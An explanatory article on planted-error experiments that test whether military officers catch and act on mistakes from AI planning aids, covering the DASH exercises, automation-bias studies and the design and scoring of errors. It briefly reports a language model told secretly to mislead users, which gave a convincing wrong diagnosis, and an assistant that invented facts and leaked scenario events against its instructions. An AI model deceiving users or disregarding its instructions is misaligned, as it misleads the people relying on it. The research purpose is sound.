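# Planted errors as ground truth in experiments on military decision support

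## What is a planted-error experiment, and why would a military study use one?

A planted-error experiment measures how well people catch the mistakes of a decision aid, which is any system, from a simple alert to a language model, that gives a user information or a recommendation for a decision. The experimenter puts a wrong output, the planted error, into the aid and records whether participants notice it and whether they act on it. Because the experimenter chose the error, they know from the start that the output is wrong and can score each response against the correct answer, which serves as the ground truth. The design goes back to research on automated cockpits in the 1990s. Armed forces have reason to use it now because they are trying out AI tools that propose plans, and they expect users to catch the tools' mistakes.

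Much of this work concerns staff products, the documents that a military staff prepares for its commander. Suppose a logistics officer has to estimate the fuel for a three-day road move by 40 trucks, each of which burns 100 litres a day. An AI tool drafts the estimate, and the officer has the source papers she needs to check it. The correct total is 12,000 litres, but the experimenter has planted a figure of 4,000, the requirement for a single day, in an otherwise correct paragraph. The officer detects the error if she reports the figure as wrong, and accepts it if she signs an estimate that includes it. She also receives clean items, which are correct outputs that otherwise match the planted errors. Without them, an officer who rejected every number would appear to be the best checker in the study.

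### Why plans lack an answer key

Most of what people do with a decision aid shows little about how carefully they use it. If an aid produces twenty outputs and one is wrong, an officer who approves everything unread accepts all twenty, while an officer who checks each one accepts the nineteen correct outputs. Their decisions differ only on the wrong output. An observer who does not know which output was wrong cannot tell which officer did better, because the single rejection could have been the mistake.

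Observers can seldom check afterwards whether a military plan was the right choice, though in some fields they can look up the answer. A staff typically develops several candidate plans for a mission, called courses of action, and the commander picks one. The rejected plans are never tested against the enemy, and the one carried out may succeed through luck.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on mission analysis, the stage of US joint planning at which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. The researchers assumed that two staffs could write quite different briefs from the same documents and both be right, so they wrote no reference answer. Instead, they broke each of the ten scenarios down into small pass-or-fail requirements, 1,257 in total, and checked which ones each brief met.

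Even at that level of detail the experts disagreed. Four planners with formal joint-staff education independently marked the same 190 items, and on 26 of them they split two against two. Their overall agreement, as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42. Kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 therefore means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means that the graders always agree. The planners marked without the source documents, which may have lowered their agreement. They agreed even less on items that described a specific mistake, but in their notes they attributed this to confusing wording, since a "pass" on such an item meant that the mistake was present. *WARBENCH* (2026), which tests language models on tactical decisions and their legality, also has no fixed answer key. Instead, three experts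 in military law turned principles such as proportionality into checklists.

A planted error gives an experiment a known mistake even when the plan as a whole has no agreed right answer. Planners may disagree about where a brigade should make its main attack but still agree on how much fuel 40 trucks burn in three days. The experimenter can therefore put a wrong fuel figure in the plan and be certain that it is an error. The method suits errors that people can check against a document, a map or a calculation. A poor choice of main attack is arguably a more dangerous mistake, but it is much harder to plant because some competent officer may defend it.

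### Grading by experts: the DASH experiments

The main alternative is to have experts grade the finished plans. The Army did so for CADET, a tool that expands a commander's concept into a detailed schedule of tasks. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) reports that nine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, marked plans on a scale of 1 to 10 without knowing which ones came from the software. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and those of human staffs 4.4. The standard deviation was about 2, and judges differed sharply over the same product. Some disliked the software's more detailed schedules, apparently because they assumed that staff officers had wasted time on them. With only twenty packages and such varied scores, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two were equally good.

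The US Air Force ran a larger comparison in 2025, in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For DASH 2, that summer, seven software teams had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude, who took part in the programme, cautioned that some of the AI plans were not viable, and the faults were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said a tool might, for example, recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the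 service's own release, nevertheless put the software's accuracy on a par with people's. Both statements can be true if the human crews' plans had faults too.

DASH 3 followed in September. American, Canadian and British operators and AI tools worked on problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley gave the results that later coverage repeated. The operators took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

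Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* says only that the Air Force evaluated what was viable. Neither that article nor the official release identifies the graders, states their criteria or reports how often two graders agreed, and neither gives a rate for any tool but the best. These omissions are serious, given the agreement figures from the planners in *MA-Bench*.

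Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, gave Breaking Defense several reasons to be cautious about the human operators' 48% rate. The organisers had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the systems they knew, after reading about 20 pages of briefing notes. Meanwhile, the company behind the tool with the 97% rate had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents so that its software could process them.

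Even if both rates are exactly right, they don't measure what an operator does when a tool recommends a bad plan. Claude concluded from DASH 2 that a human would have to stay involved for the foreseeable future to make sure the plans were viable. Grading the tool's output cannot show whether that person would spot the infrared weapon recommended under a cloudy sky. A planted-error version of DASH 2 would give battle managers that recommendation, with the weather report among their papers, and count how many rejected it.

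The same goes for two other findings from DASH 3. Ohlund reported that his team observed no hallucinations, meaning output that a language model has made up. This reflects well on the tools, but an experiment in which no invented output appears can't show how operators would respond to it. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, began as a sceptic but came to trust the tools more, and rated their output in some cases as an 80% solution. Her trust may have been justified, but checking that would require knowing what the missing 20% was and whether she noticed it.

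The Air Force has since kept to similar measures. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports early results from a follow-on event in May 2026, again about faster decisions and a larger number of viable options. After a later DASH experiment, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* (Henley) quoted Ohlund on his plan to give crews ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". As the problems become more ambiguous, the grade for whether an option is viable will depend more on who awards it.

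### Automation bias and the first experiments

The underlying worry is automation bias, which means giving an automated output more weight than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong output from a decision aid. For example, an analyst marks an enemy battery on the map because the aid reported it, although a patrol has just found the position empty. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no prompt. For example, a patrol has seen a battery, but the analyst leaves it off the map because the aid raised no alert.

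In the 1990s, psychologist Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago, Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University and Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center set out to measure both. Aviation Today (2000) covered their paper, *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, as a warning about cockpit design. Skitka describes the experiment in more detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

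Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft through eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do, and the other half had only the map and the gauges.

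The researchers planned the aid's failures in advance. On six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt, and on another six it gave a directive that the map or the gauges contradicted. The researchers spread both kinds of failure evenly across the types of event. They told the aided students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate, so every student could have caught every failure. When the aid gave no prompt, the researchers counted an omission error only if the student did nothing, because any button press, right or wrong, showed awareness of the event. When the aid gave a wrong directive, they counted a commission error if the student followed it.

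| Mean per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events without a scripted failure | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 without a prompt | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The second row is informative because the unaided students faced the same six events and missed almost none, so the events were easy to see. Students with the aid missed about two in five. (Skitka's discussion puts their accuracy on these events at 65%, but her own means give 59%.) The scoring of these events was lenient, since any button press counted as a response. That may partly explain why unaided students responded to 97% of them but responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 routine events. The gap between the two groups is far too wide for lenient scoring to explain,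 since the same rule applied to both.

Commission errors were even more common. Students followed nearly two in three wrong directives, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted the directives. Only one student followed none of the six, and 23% followed all of them. Unaided students received no directives, so the commission error rate has no comparison group, and Skitka presented it as a baseline.

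The bottom row shows why the researchers had to script failures. Aided students gave about eleven more correct responses than unaided students on routine events and about six fewer on the twelve failures, a net gain of five. Researchers who recorded only total performance would have recommended the aid without finding that it made students worse at handling the failures.

In a second experiment, the team tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs and faced the same twelve failures. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each directive made a difference to either kind of error. Students whose training described omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for students who had ordinary training. They missed just as many unprompted events as everyone else.

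The participants were students earning course credit, and they could catch the aid's errors by looking at a gauge a few centimetres away on the same screen. But a staff officer who doubts a fuel figure has to find the right annex and redo the sum, perhaps at three in the morning. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argued in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the Army cannot assume civilian findings will carry over to combat. He wants it to run its own experiments at its combat training centres, with stress, fatigue and tempo as variables.

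The aids have also changed, and now include language models. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and it writes its answers by making these predictions one after another. Because the training favours wording like a competent writer's, a false unit location or an invented doctrine reference tends to appear in the same fluent staff prose as a true one.

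Four things can distort the results of a planted-error experiment. People often respond unusually badly to the first error of an aid that has so far been right (the first-failure effect), so a study with a single planted error may measure little else. The error rate, the share of the aid's outputs that are wrong, affects how closely people check. The students in Skitka's study met twelve failures in 100 events, and they might have checked less closely if the aid had failed once in a thousand. Errors also differ in salience, or how easily someone can notice them with the information at hand, so an experimenter can raise or lower the number of catches by choosing easier or harder errors. Participants who know or suspect that errors have been planted may check more carefully than they would at work (participant awareness).

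## How is an error written and placed in a staff product?

To plant one wrong number in a staff product, an experimenter first has to produce a document in which every other number is right. Typing the error takes far less time than establishing that the number is wrong, that participants had the means to catch it and that it would have damaged the plan. In an invented logistics estimate, a battalion will advance overnight with 40 tracked vehicles, each burning 200 litres of fuel an hour for 12 hours. It needs 96,000 litres, but the experimenter writes 69,000 in the draft.

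### Choosing the task and writing the clean version

Participants must be able to do the task without the aid, or a missed error may show only that they lacked the skill to find it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compared West Point cadets with the general public, asked participants to tell their own side's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. They first practised on five aircraft, with clear images, no time pressure and immediate feedback, which also gave the researchers a baseline for each person. A fuel study could first ask each officer to work out one requirement by hand, then analyse the results of those who got it wrong separately.

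Participants also shouldn't know the answer from elsewhere. Language models may have read about any famous battle, so Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, removed the names, dates and places from ten battle scenarios and then asked the models whether each one resembled a known battle. The models guessed wrong all ten times. Officers study battles too, and some might recognise a scenario that a model did not, so a study with officers should ask them the same question at the end of the session.

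The experimenter then writes the source papers, which set the facts of the scenario, before writing the staff product that draws on them. The essential source for the fuel estimate is a short table in an annex.

| Fuel annex: planning data | |
|---|---|
| Tracked vehicles taking part | 40 |
| Fuel use per vehicle | 200 litres an hour |
| Running time, halts already deducted | 12 hours |
| Load of one tanker | 10,000 litres |

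The clean draft contains the sentence "Ten tankers will carry the 96,000 litres that the advance requires." A second person, who has not seen the calculation, redoes it from the table. Forty vehicles using 200 litres an hour each need 8,000 litres an hour, or 96,000 litres over 12 hours. The same person traces every other claim in the draft to its source, including those that nobody intends to corrupt.

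The answer key can be incomplete if no one checks the original document for existing errors. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted 450 errors in 150 published academic papers and tested whether Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro could find a sample of them. In one paper on supply chains, the model reported six errors, none of which the researchers had planted. They could not tell whether the model had invented all six or found real defects, because no expert had reviewed the original. They also cite a study by Lovering and colleagues in which most of the unplanted items that models flagged proved on review to be real mistakes. If an officer reports a real mistake that the experimenter overlooked, a scorer working from the list of planted errors would wrongly record a false alarm. A real operation order from the archives is therefore a risky starting point unless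 someone checks it line by line.

### Turning a claim into an error

The claim to corrupt should have one right value that the source papers establish, and a decision should depend on it. The fuel total qualifies because it determines how many tankers the staff sends. The tanker commander's name also has one right value, but getting it wrong probably wouldn't change the plan.

The experimenter can invent the wrong value or borrow it from real mistakes. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) derives its categories of error from the corrections that newspapers publish. A staff college could do something similar with the amendments that headquarters issue to their own orders, although these would leave out errors that nobody noticed. For the mistakes of AI tools, an experimenter can follow *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025),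 which turns language models' mistakes into reusable test items. Medical experts validated a subset of the items. The figure of 69,000 swaps the first two digits of the right answer, which is the kind of slip a typist makes. An experimenter who wanted errors typical of a language model could have several models do the calculation many times and keep the wrong answers.

The wrong sentence and its clean twin should then differ only in what the error requires.

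| | Clean twin | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the draft | Ten tankers will carry the 96,000 litres that the advance requires. | Seven tankers will carry the 69,000 litres that the advance requires. |
| Check against the annex | 40 × 200 × 12 = 96,000, which matches | 40 × 200 × 12 = 96,000, which is 27,000 more than the draft allows |
| Effect on the plan | The tankers supply all 12 hours | The tankers' fuel lasts a little over eight and a half hours |

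In the planted version, each vehicle would have to burn 675 litres of its own reserves over the final three hours and more. If the commander is counting on full tanks for an attack at dawn, the battalion will arrive without enough fuel to carry it out as planned.

The planted sentence changes the number of tankers as well as the total, since seven tankers are enough for 69,000 litres. If the experimenter had left "ten tankers" beside the wrong total, an alert reader could have suspected an error without opening the annex. Either version is legitimate, but they test different things, so the experimenter should choose deliberately. The same choice arises if the total also appears in a summary on the first page.

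### Making sure that participants could have caught it

The closest published model for this stage is Alharbi (2026), *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, which criticises studies of this kind for rarely showing that anyone could have detected their errors. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and used language models as the reviewers. A language model proposed the errors, and find-and-replace edits inserted them. An automated screen and a further review then checked whether reviewers could detect them, though Alharbi does not say who did the further review. Each edit left the contradicting evidence in place. For example, when an abstract's claim of a 2.25-fold speed-up became 2.5-fold, the results section kept the original figure. Alharbi also froze the answer key so that nobody could adjust it to fit the reviews.

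Nine of Alharbi's errors could be caught only by checking a figure. Some of his model reviewers received the text without the figures, so their failure to catch those errors doesn't show how carefully they read. A military study would have the same problem if the fuel annex failed to load on some officers' screens. The experimenter needs to confirm that each participant had the annex and, if the software allows it, check whether they opened it.

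Experts who did not write the scenario then judge whether the claim is wrong on every reasonable reading of the sources, and whether believing it would change what the staff does. It helps to give them clean and planted versions without labels, because someone who knows where the error is will seldom doubt that it is one. A strict rule is to drop any item on which the experts disagree. The planners who marked *MA-Bench* disagreed even on narrow items, so a study should expect to lose some items.

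A claim can be wrong without changing the decision. Had the planted draft put the requirement at 94,000 litres, the staff would still have sent ten tankers. *SIRIS* (2026), which tests AI models on research into computer systems, builds this distinction into pairs of problems. Both problems in a pair contain a recommended design and the same flaw in the simulation behind it, but the flaw makes the recommendation wrong in only one of them. About a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose a design other than the reference answer, and some abandoned sound recommendations. The subjects were models rather than people, but a logistics study could use the same method. It could include both the 94,000-litre and the 69,000-litre drafts and check whether officers who notice the error also judge correctly whether the plan has to change.

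Experimenters also want errors that a real aid might produce, and this can weaken the ground truth. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) simulated an emergency medicine AI aid that gave each participant nine correct and three incorrect recommendations about blood transfusions and neurosurgery. To make the errors seem realistic, the study placed them on interventions that a statistical model had rated as borderline. But the nearer a case is to the borderline, the more easily a competent clinician could defend the "wrong" advice. Arithmetic errors mostly avoid this conflict, since 69,000 litres is a believable figure but still plainly wrong.

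A pilot study with a handful of officers tests whether this holds. Suppose the first version of the annex listed 12 hours for the advance without mentioning halts. One officer assumes that the column will stand still for four of those hours, with each engine idling at 40 litres an hour. She calculates 70,400 litres, decides that 69,000 is close enough and approves the draft. Her reasoning is sound and the annex is at fault, so the final version specifies that the running time excludes halts. The experimenter should also tell some pilot participants to check the fuel figure. If officers who know where to look and have plenty of time still miss the error, the source papers are unclear and a detection rate from the main study would mean little.

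### Deciding who sees which version

An officer who judged both versions of the same sentence would notice the manipulation, so the study needs to show each officer only one. One method uses two claims, one about fuel and one about drinking water, each with a clean and a planted version. A random half of the officers receive the wrong fuel figure and the right water figure, and the other half receive the reverse. Researchers can then tell whether officers suspect the water figure more than the fuel figure even when it is right.

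*Trust or Verify?* (2025), a trial of physicians in Pakistan that Muhammad Junaid Akhtar and colleagues registered before it began, used separate groups. Both groups were to diagnose the same six cases, in random order, with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the six recommendations would contain deliberate errors for one group, and none would for the other. The people scoring the answers would not know which group a physician belonged to. The clean group shows how physicians handle recommendations without planted errors, which the swapped design cannot show because every participant in it meets an error. But any difference in skill between the groups affects the result, and the plan was for only 25 physicians in each. With so few participants, the swapped design has an advantage because it compares each officer's response to the planted error with the same officer's response to a clean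 item.

### Four types of error

A false unit location needs a report or a map that contradicts it. For example, the draft has B Company at the northern bridge, while the latest situation report has it at the southern one. With both papers open, a check should take under a minute. (This and the other times given here are rough guesses for a packet of about fifteen pages, which a pilot would replace with measurements.) The main difficulty is that units move. If the situation report is three hours old, a participant may reasonably suppose that B Company has since gone north, so the papers must show times and rule out a later move. The size of the displacement also matters. In a six-figure grid reference, changing the last digit by one moves a unit 100 metres, which may make no difference to the plan, while changing the first digit by one moves it ten kilometres and may put it somewhere implausible,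 such as in a lake.

Real systems make mistakes of this sort. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model connected to a simulation in which users defended a secure site. The model had received only a general description of the site, and it placed the main entrance on the north side, beside the access road, although the map showed water to the north. This is a good example to copy when planting errors because anyone who looked at the map could have caught it.

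To expose a miscalculated logistics figure, a participant has to find the planning data and redo the sum. For the fuel total, that means one table and two multiplications, perhaps a minute or two of work. The check needed depends on how the error arose. If the draft takes 150 litres an hour from the row for a lighter vehicle and correctly multiplies 40 × 150 × 12 to get 72,000, an officer who only redoes the arithmetic will confirm the wrong total. She has to compare the rate with the table to find the error. Misplaced entries can be hard to see because every value is genuine. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers swapped rows and columns in a table of data from published studies, entered wrong dates and pasted in stray text. The language model that checked the table caught one of the ten wrong dates and none of the swaps. An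 experimenter who swaps entries should make sure the two values differ enough to affect the decision.

A draft can misquote a real paragraph of doctrine, the official guidance on how a force operates, or cite one that does not exist. In the fuel scenario, the draft might cite a paragraph that allows tankers to halt without armed escort. If the paragraph exists and requires an escort, a participant with the manual can look it up in two or three minutes. An invented paragraph takes longer, because the participant has to search until they are satisfied that it isn't there, and may wonder whether it comes from another edition. The packet should therefore list the publications and editions that apply. The writer also has to check that the invented reference does not match a real one, and that allied officers in the sample do not follow different national rules. Small changes of wording are risky,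 because changing "should" to "may" produces a misquotation, but the experts have to agree that it changes what the staff is allowed to do.

A missing item is the hardest of the four errors to write. Suppose the engineers' report closes one bridge on the supply route to loaded tankers, and the draft describes the route but omits the bridge. The participant has to compare the whole report with the draft, which could take five minutes or more. *For the record*, a review of software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes, says omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. In one simulation it cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, though that time covered all editing, not just finding omissions.

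A summary normally leaves things out, so an experimenter who plants an omission must establish that the missing item belonged there. For example, the commander's guidance could require the staff to list every obstacle on the route. Deletion can also leave traces, such as a numbered list that skips from three to five or a later mention of "the closed bridge" that the summary no longer explains. The planted version is also a sentence shorter than its clean twin. Adding a harmless sentence evens out the length, but the experimenter must then verify that sentence too.

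### Three ways of delivering the error

The same wrong sentence can reach the participant in three ways. With a fixed script, the experimenter writes everything the aid will display. With a hand-edited output, a language model drafts the document and the experimenter makes one claim in it false. The third option is a live model instructed to make mistakes during the session.

| | Control over the error | Realism | Risk of additional errors |
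|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Every participant reads the same words | Depends on the writer; the aid cannot answer unforeseen questions | Low once a second person has checked the script |
| Hand-edited model output | Same as a script once the text is frozen | Prose from a real model, apart from the edit | Moderate, since the model's own mistakes may remain |
| Live model told to err | Wording varies, and the error may vary too | High; participants can question the model | High, and often visible only in the logs |

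Researchers who need a set number of failures usually script them, as Skitka's team did with its twelve. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* simulated its aid to control how accurate the recommendations were. Scripted output can still be convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. But an officer who asks where the 69,000 came from can't get an explanation from a script.

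How much work that takes depends on how often participants ask questions. Price and colleagues recorded about one substantive question per person in each ten-minute session with their assistant, so a few prepared answers might have covered most of them. But their ten participants were employees of the simulation company CAE with no military experience, and the researchers suspected the task was too simple to prompt many questions. An officer preparing a real estimate might ask far more.

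The physician trial took the middle course. According to NEJM Clinician, the trial ran with 44 physicians, and the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into suggestions from ChatGPT. This keeps the model's phrasing and layout, which may be part of what persuades people. The experimenter first has to check the model's draft as thoroughly as they would check a script, then make the edit match the surrounding text. If the rest of the estimate rounds to the nearest thousand and the planted figure is 69,240, a reader may notice the change in style before the error in content.

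Having a live model write the error is the easiest method to set up but the hardest to score. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o Mini which heart disorder causes a particular abnormal sound, with a hidden instruction to mislead the user as convincingly as possible. The model chose aortic stenosis instead of the correct answer, atrial septal defect, a hole between the heart's upper chambers. Without the instruction it usually answered correctly. The instruction also called for a very short explanation, and the model wrote that aortic stenosis makes the heart work harder and so changes the timing of its sounds. The experimenter therefore has to check the supporting argument as well as the answer. Another participant might get a different argument, or a wrong answer that is easier to detect.

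A model makes mistakes even when nobody instructs it to. When users of Price and colleagues' assistant asked whether more armed units were available, it said yes, although its instructions listed only one. It also revealed upcoming events in the scenario despite an instruction not to. When asked where the entrance was, it sometimes invented a location and sometimes acknowledged that it had no such information. Two officers in the same condition can therefore receive different information. The researchers judged from the assistant's logs whether its advice was credible, and did not measure its accuracy objectively. A planted-error study that used a live model would need experts to review every log before anyone could compute a detection rate.

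A sensible compromise is for the experimenter to generate dozens of wrong drafts in advance with an instruction like the one above, then choose the most suitable, check it and freeze it. Every participant then reads the same mistake, in wording that a model produced.

### Where in the document, and how far apart

The error should appear where a reader would expect that kind of claim. In the standard five-paragraph order, fuel belongs in the fourth paragraph, on sustainment, so a fuel total among the enemy dispositions would draw attention even if it were correct. Participants also have to see the error. In the physician trial, consulting ChatGPT was optional and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians in the group with errors may never have seen one. A military study can require officers to sign each paragraph, or at least log which pages they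 open, and so distinguish those who never saw the error from those who saw it and let it pass.

Readers tire, so an error's position in the document can affect how they respond to it. It is simpler to keep the text in its normal order and rotate which claims are wrong across officers, so that some see their error early and others late. Moving a paragraph, such as the one on fuel, would make the document look strange.

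When a document contains several errors, each needs its own evidence. For example, a draft might give the wrong fuel total and also wrongly put the number of vehicles at 48. An officer who trusts the 48 calculates 115,200 litres and reports the total as wrong, and the scorer has to decide whether to give her full, partial or no credit for the vehicle error. Two errors that the same annex exposes also tend to be found or missed together, since an officer who opens it to check the first will probably see the second. Using separate sources avoids this, as does placing a few correct and equally checkable claims between errors. The number of errors also matters because it sets the error rate.

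Readers can learn to spot planted errors that follow a regular pattern. Parekh and colleagues put exactly three errors in every paper: a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase. A human reader would probably have noticed this after a few papers and stopped looking in each one after finding the third error. In the scored sample, 37 of the 60 absurd phrases were "dolphin choir", which a person could start searching for after seeing it once. In a set of staff products, some should contain no error and others two, with the types in no fixed order.

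Experimenters also choose how much correct material comes before the first error. Dratsch and colleagues made the suggestions on the first ten mammograms correct, to establish the system's credibility, and then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. If the first document contained an error, participants would have no record by which to judge the aid.

Researchers have to log all of these details before the first participant arrives. Parekh and colleagues recorded an identifier, the document, the page, and the original and replacement text for every error. A study with officers should also record the location of the evidence, the experts' verdicts and the version each officer received. For the fuel item, the entry would show that 69,000 replaced 96,000 and seven tankers replaced ten in the sustainment paragraph, and that the evidence of the error is in the planning table in the fuel annex.

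## How are detection and acceptance scored?

Researchers score each planted error twice, once for detection and once for acceptance, because an officer may notice an error and use it anyway, or miss it and still leave it out of her own work. In the fuel scenario, the draft estimate gives 69,000 litres and seven tankers, when the advance needs 96,000 litres and ten. An officer could notice or miss this error, and in either case could use the wrong figures or leave them out, which makes four possible responses.

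| | Her signed estimate contains the 69,000 | Her signed estimate does not |
|---|---|---|
| She reports the figure as wrong | She queries it in the margin, gets no answer before the deadline and signs | She redoes the sum and corrects the figure |
| She reports nothing | She never checks the figure | She always works out fuel from the annex herself, so she skips that part of the draft |

A study that counted only reports would give the same score to the officer who never checked the figure and the officer who did her own sum but reported nothing. A study that looked only at signed estimates would treat the officer who queried the figure but still signed as if she had noticed nothing. That officer needs a quicker answer from the logistics branch, and training in how to spot errors would do little for her. Her case is realistic, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people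 choose among AI advisers, cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

Officers may correct a figure without mentioning it. A scorer can find these corrections by comparing the draft with the signed version, then ask the officer at the end of the session why she made them. Researchers should decide in advance whether a silent correction counts as a detection.

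### Scoring objections in the officers' own words

An officer who writes "40 × 200 × 12 is 96,000, not 69,000" has clearly found the error, but comments like "fuel looks light, check with logistics" or "not happy with paragraph 4" are harder to score. The researchers need a scoring guide for such cases before the first session. It could give full credit for identifying the wrong claim and what is wrong with it, partial credit for identifying only the claim, and none for general unease.

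Two people then rate every comment separately, without being told which experimental group its writer was in. They can't be fully blind, because a comment about "the 69,000" reveals that its writer had the planted version. The researchers can still remove names and mix in comments from officers who had the clean version. Some of those officers will have objected to the correct figure, and the raters should judge their comments by the same guide so that the false alarm rate and the detection rate rest on the same standard.

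Suppose two raters judge whether the comments on 100 planted errors count as detections. Both accept 30 and both reject 54, so they agree on 84%. The first rater alone accepts another 10 and the second alone accepts another 6, so the first accepts 40% in total and the second 36%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.40 × 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.64, or about 53%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.66. The planners who marked *MA-Bench* reached a kappa of 0.42.

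That is respectable, but because the raters disagreed on 16 comments, the detection rate could be anywhere from 30%, if only unanimous detections count, to 46%, if one rater's vote is enough. A third blind rater can settle the disputes, but the published kappa should be the one calculated before then.

Acceptance is also hard to score in a long document. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may rely on one part of a language model's text and reject another. Among other measures, the paper suggests edit distance, the amount of text that changes between a draft and the final version. Edit distance could be badly misleading for planted errors. An officer who changes 69,000 to 96,000 and seven tankers to ten corrects the plan by altering a few characters, while one who rewrites the whole paragraph may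 keep the wrong total. Checking whether the wrong claim remains in the final version is safer, and is close to another of the paper's suggestions, scoring acceptance component by component.

### Right and wrong advice

Researchers who study reliance usually treat each output of a decision aid as advice and sort responses to both right and wrong advice into a table. The terms below come from *What is Human in Judgment?*, the aircraft-identification experiment with West Point cadets.

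| | Participant follows the advice | Participant rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

An experiment with planted errors and no clean items can fill only the bottom row. Rejecting good advice can do as much harm as following bad advice. The West Point researchers cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system.

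Some of these terms are stronger than the counts justify. The researchers acknowledge that a cadet may keep her first answer because she is sure of it, not because she distrusts the algorithm. Following one piece of wrong advice doesn't prove automation bias either. If an aid is right 99 times in 100 and each check takes an hour, an officer who follows it without checking may be trusting it the right amount.

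Most researchers have paid more attention to how people respond to wrong advice than to right advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Thirteen measured over-reliance, or agreement with wrong advice, and only eight measured under-reliance, or rejection of right advice. This gap matters when testing a remedy. If a training course cuts the acceptance of planted errors from 40% to 20%, the officers may have become better judges of advice, or they may have become suspicious of all of it.

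### Telling good judgement from general suspicion

Two officers, Adams and Brook, each review 20 claims, of which 4 are planted errors and 16 are clean. Each reports 3 of the 4 errors, a detection rate of 75%. Adams also wrongly reports 2 of the 16 clean claims, and Brook wrongly reports 8. A commander who received Brook's list of 11 suspect claims would find that most were clean.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, offers a way to score the difference. It assumes that every claim gives the reader some impression of wrongness. Planted errors tend to give a stronger impression than clean items, but the two sets overlap. The officer reports any claim whose impression passes her personal threshold. Researchers can then estimate how far apart the two sets are for her, written d′ ("d-prime"), and where she puts her threshold, written c:

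d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) below which a proportion p of the area under the curve lies. Half of the area lies below the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets have a function for calculating z.

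| | Adams | Brook |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 3/4 = 0.75, z = 0.67 | 3/4 = 0.75, z = 0.67 |
| False alarm rate | 2/16 = 0.125, z = −1.15 | 8/16 = 0.5, z = 0 |
| d′ | 0.67 − (−1.15) = 1.82 | 0.67 − 0 = 0.67 |
| c | −0.5 × (0.67 − 1.15) = 0.24 | −0.5 × (0.67 + 0) = −0.34 |

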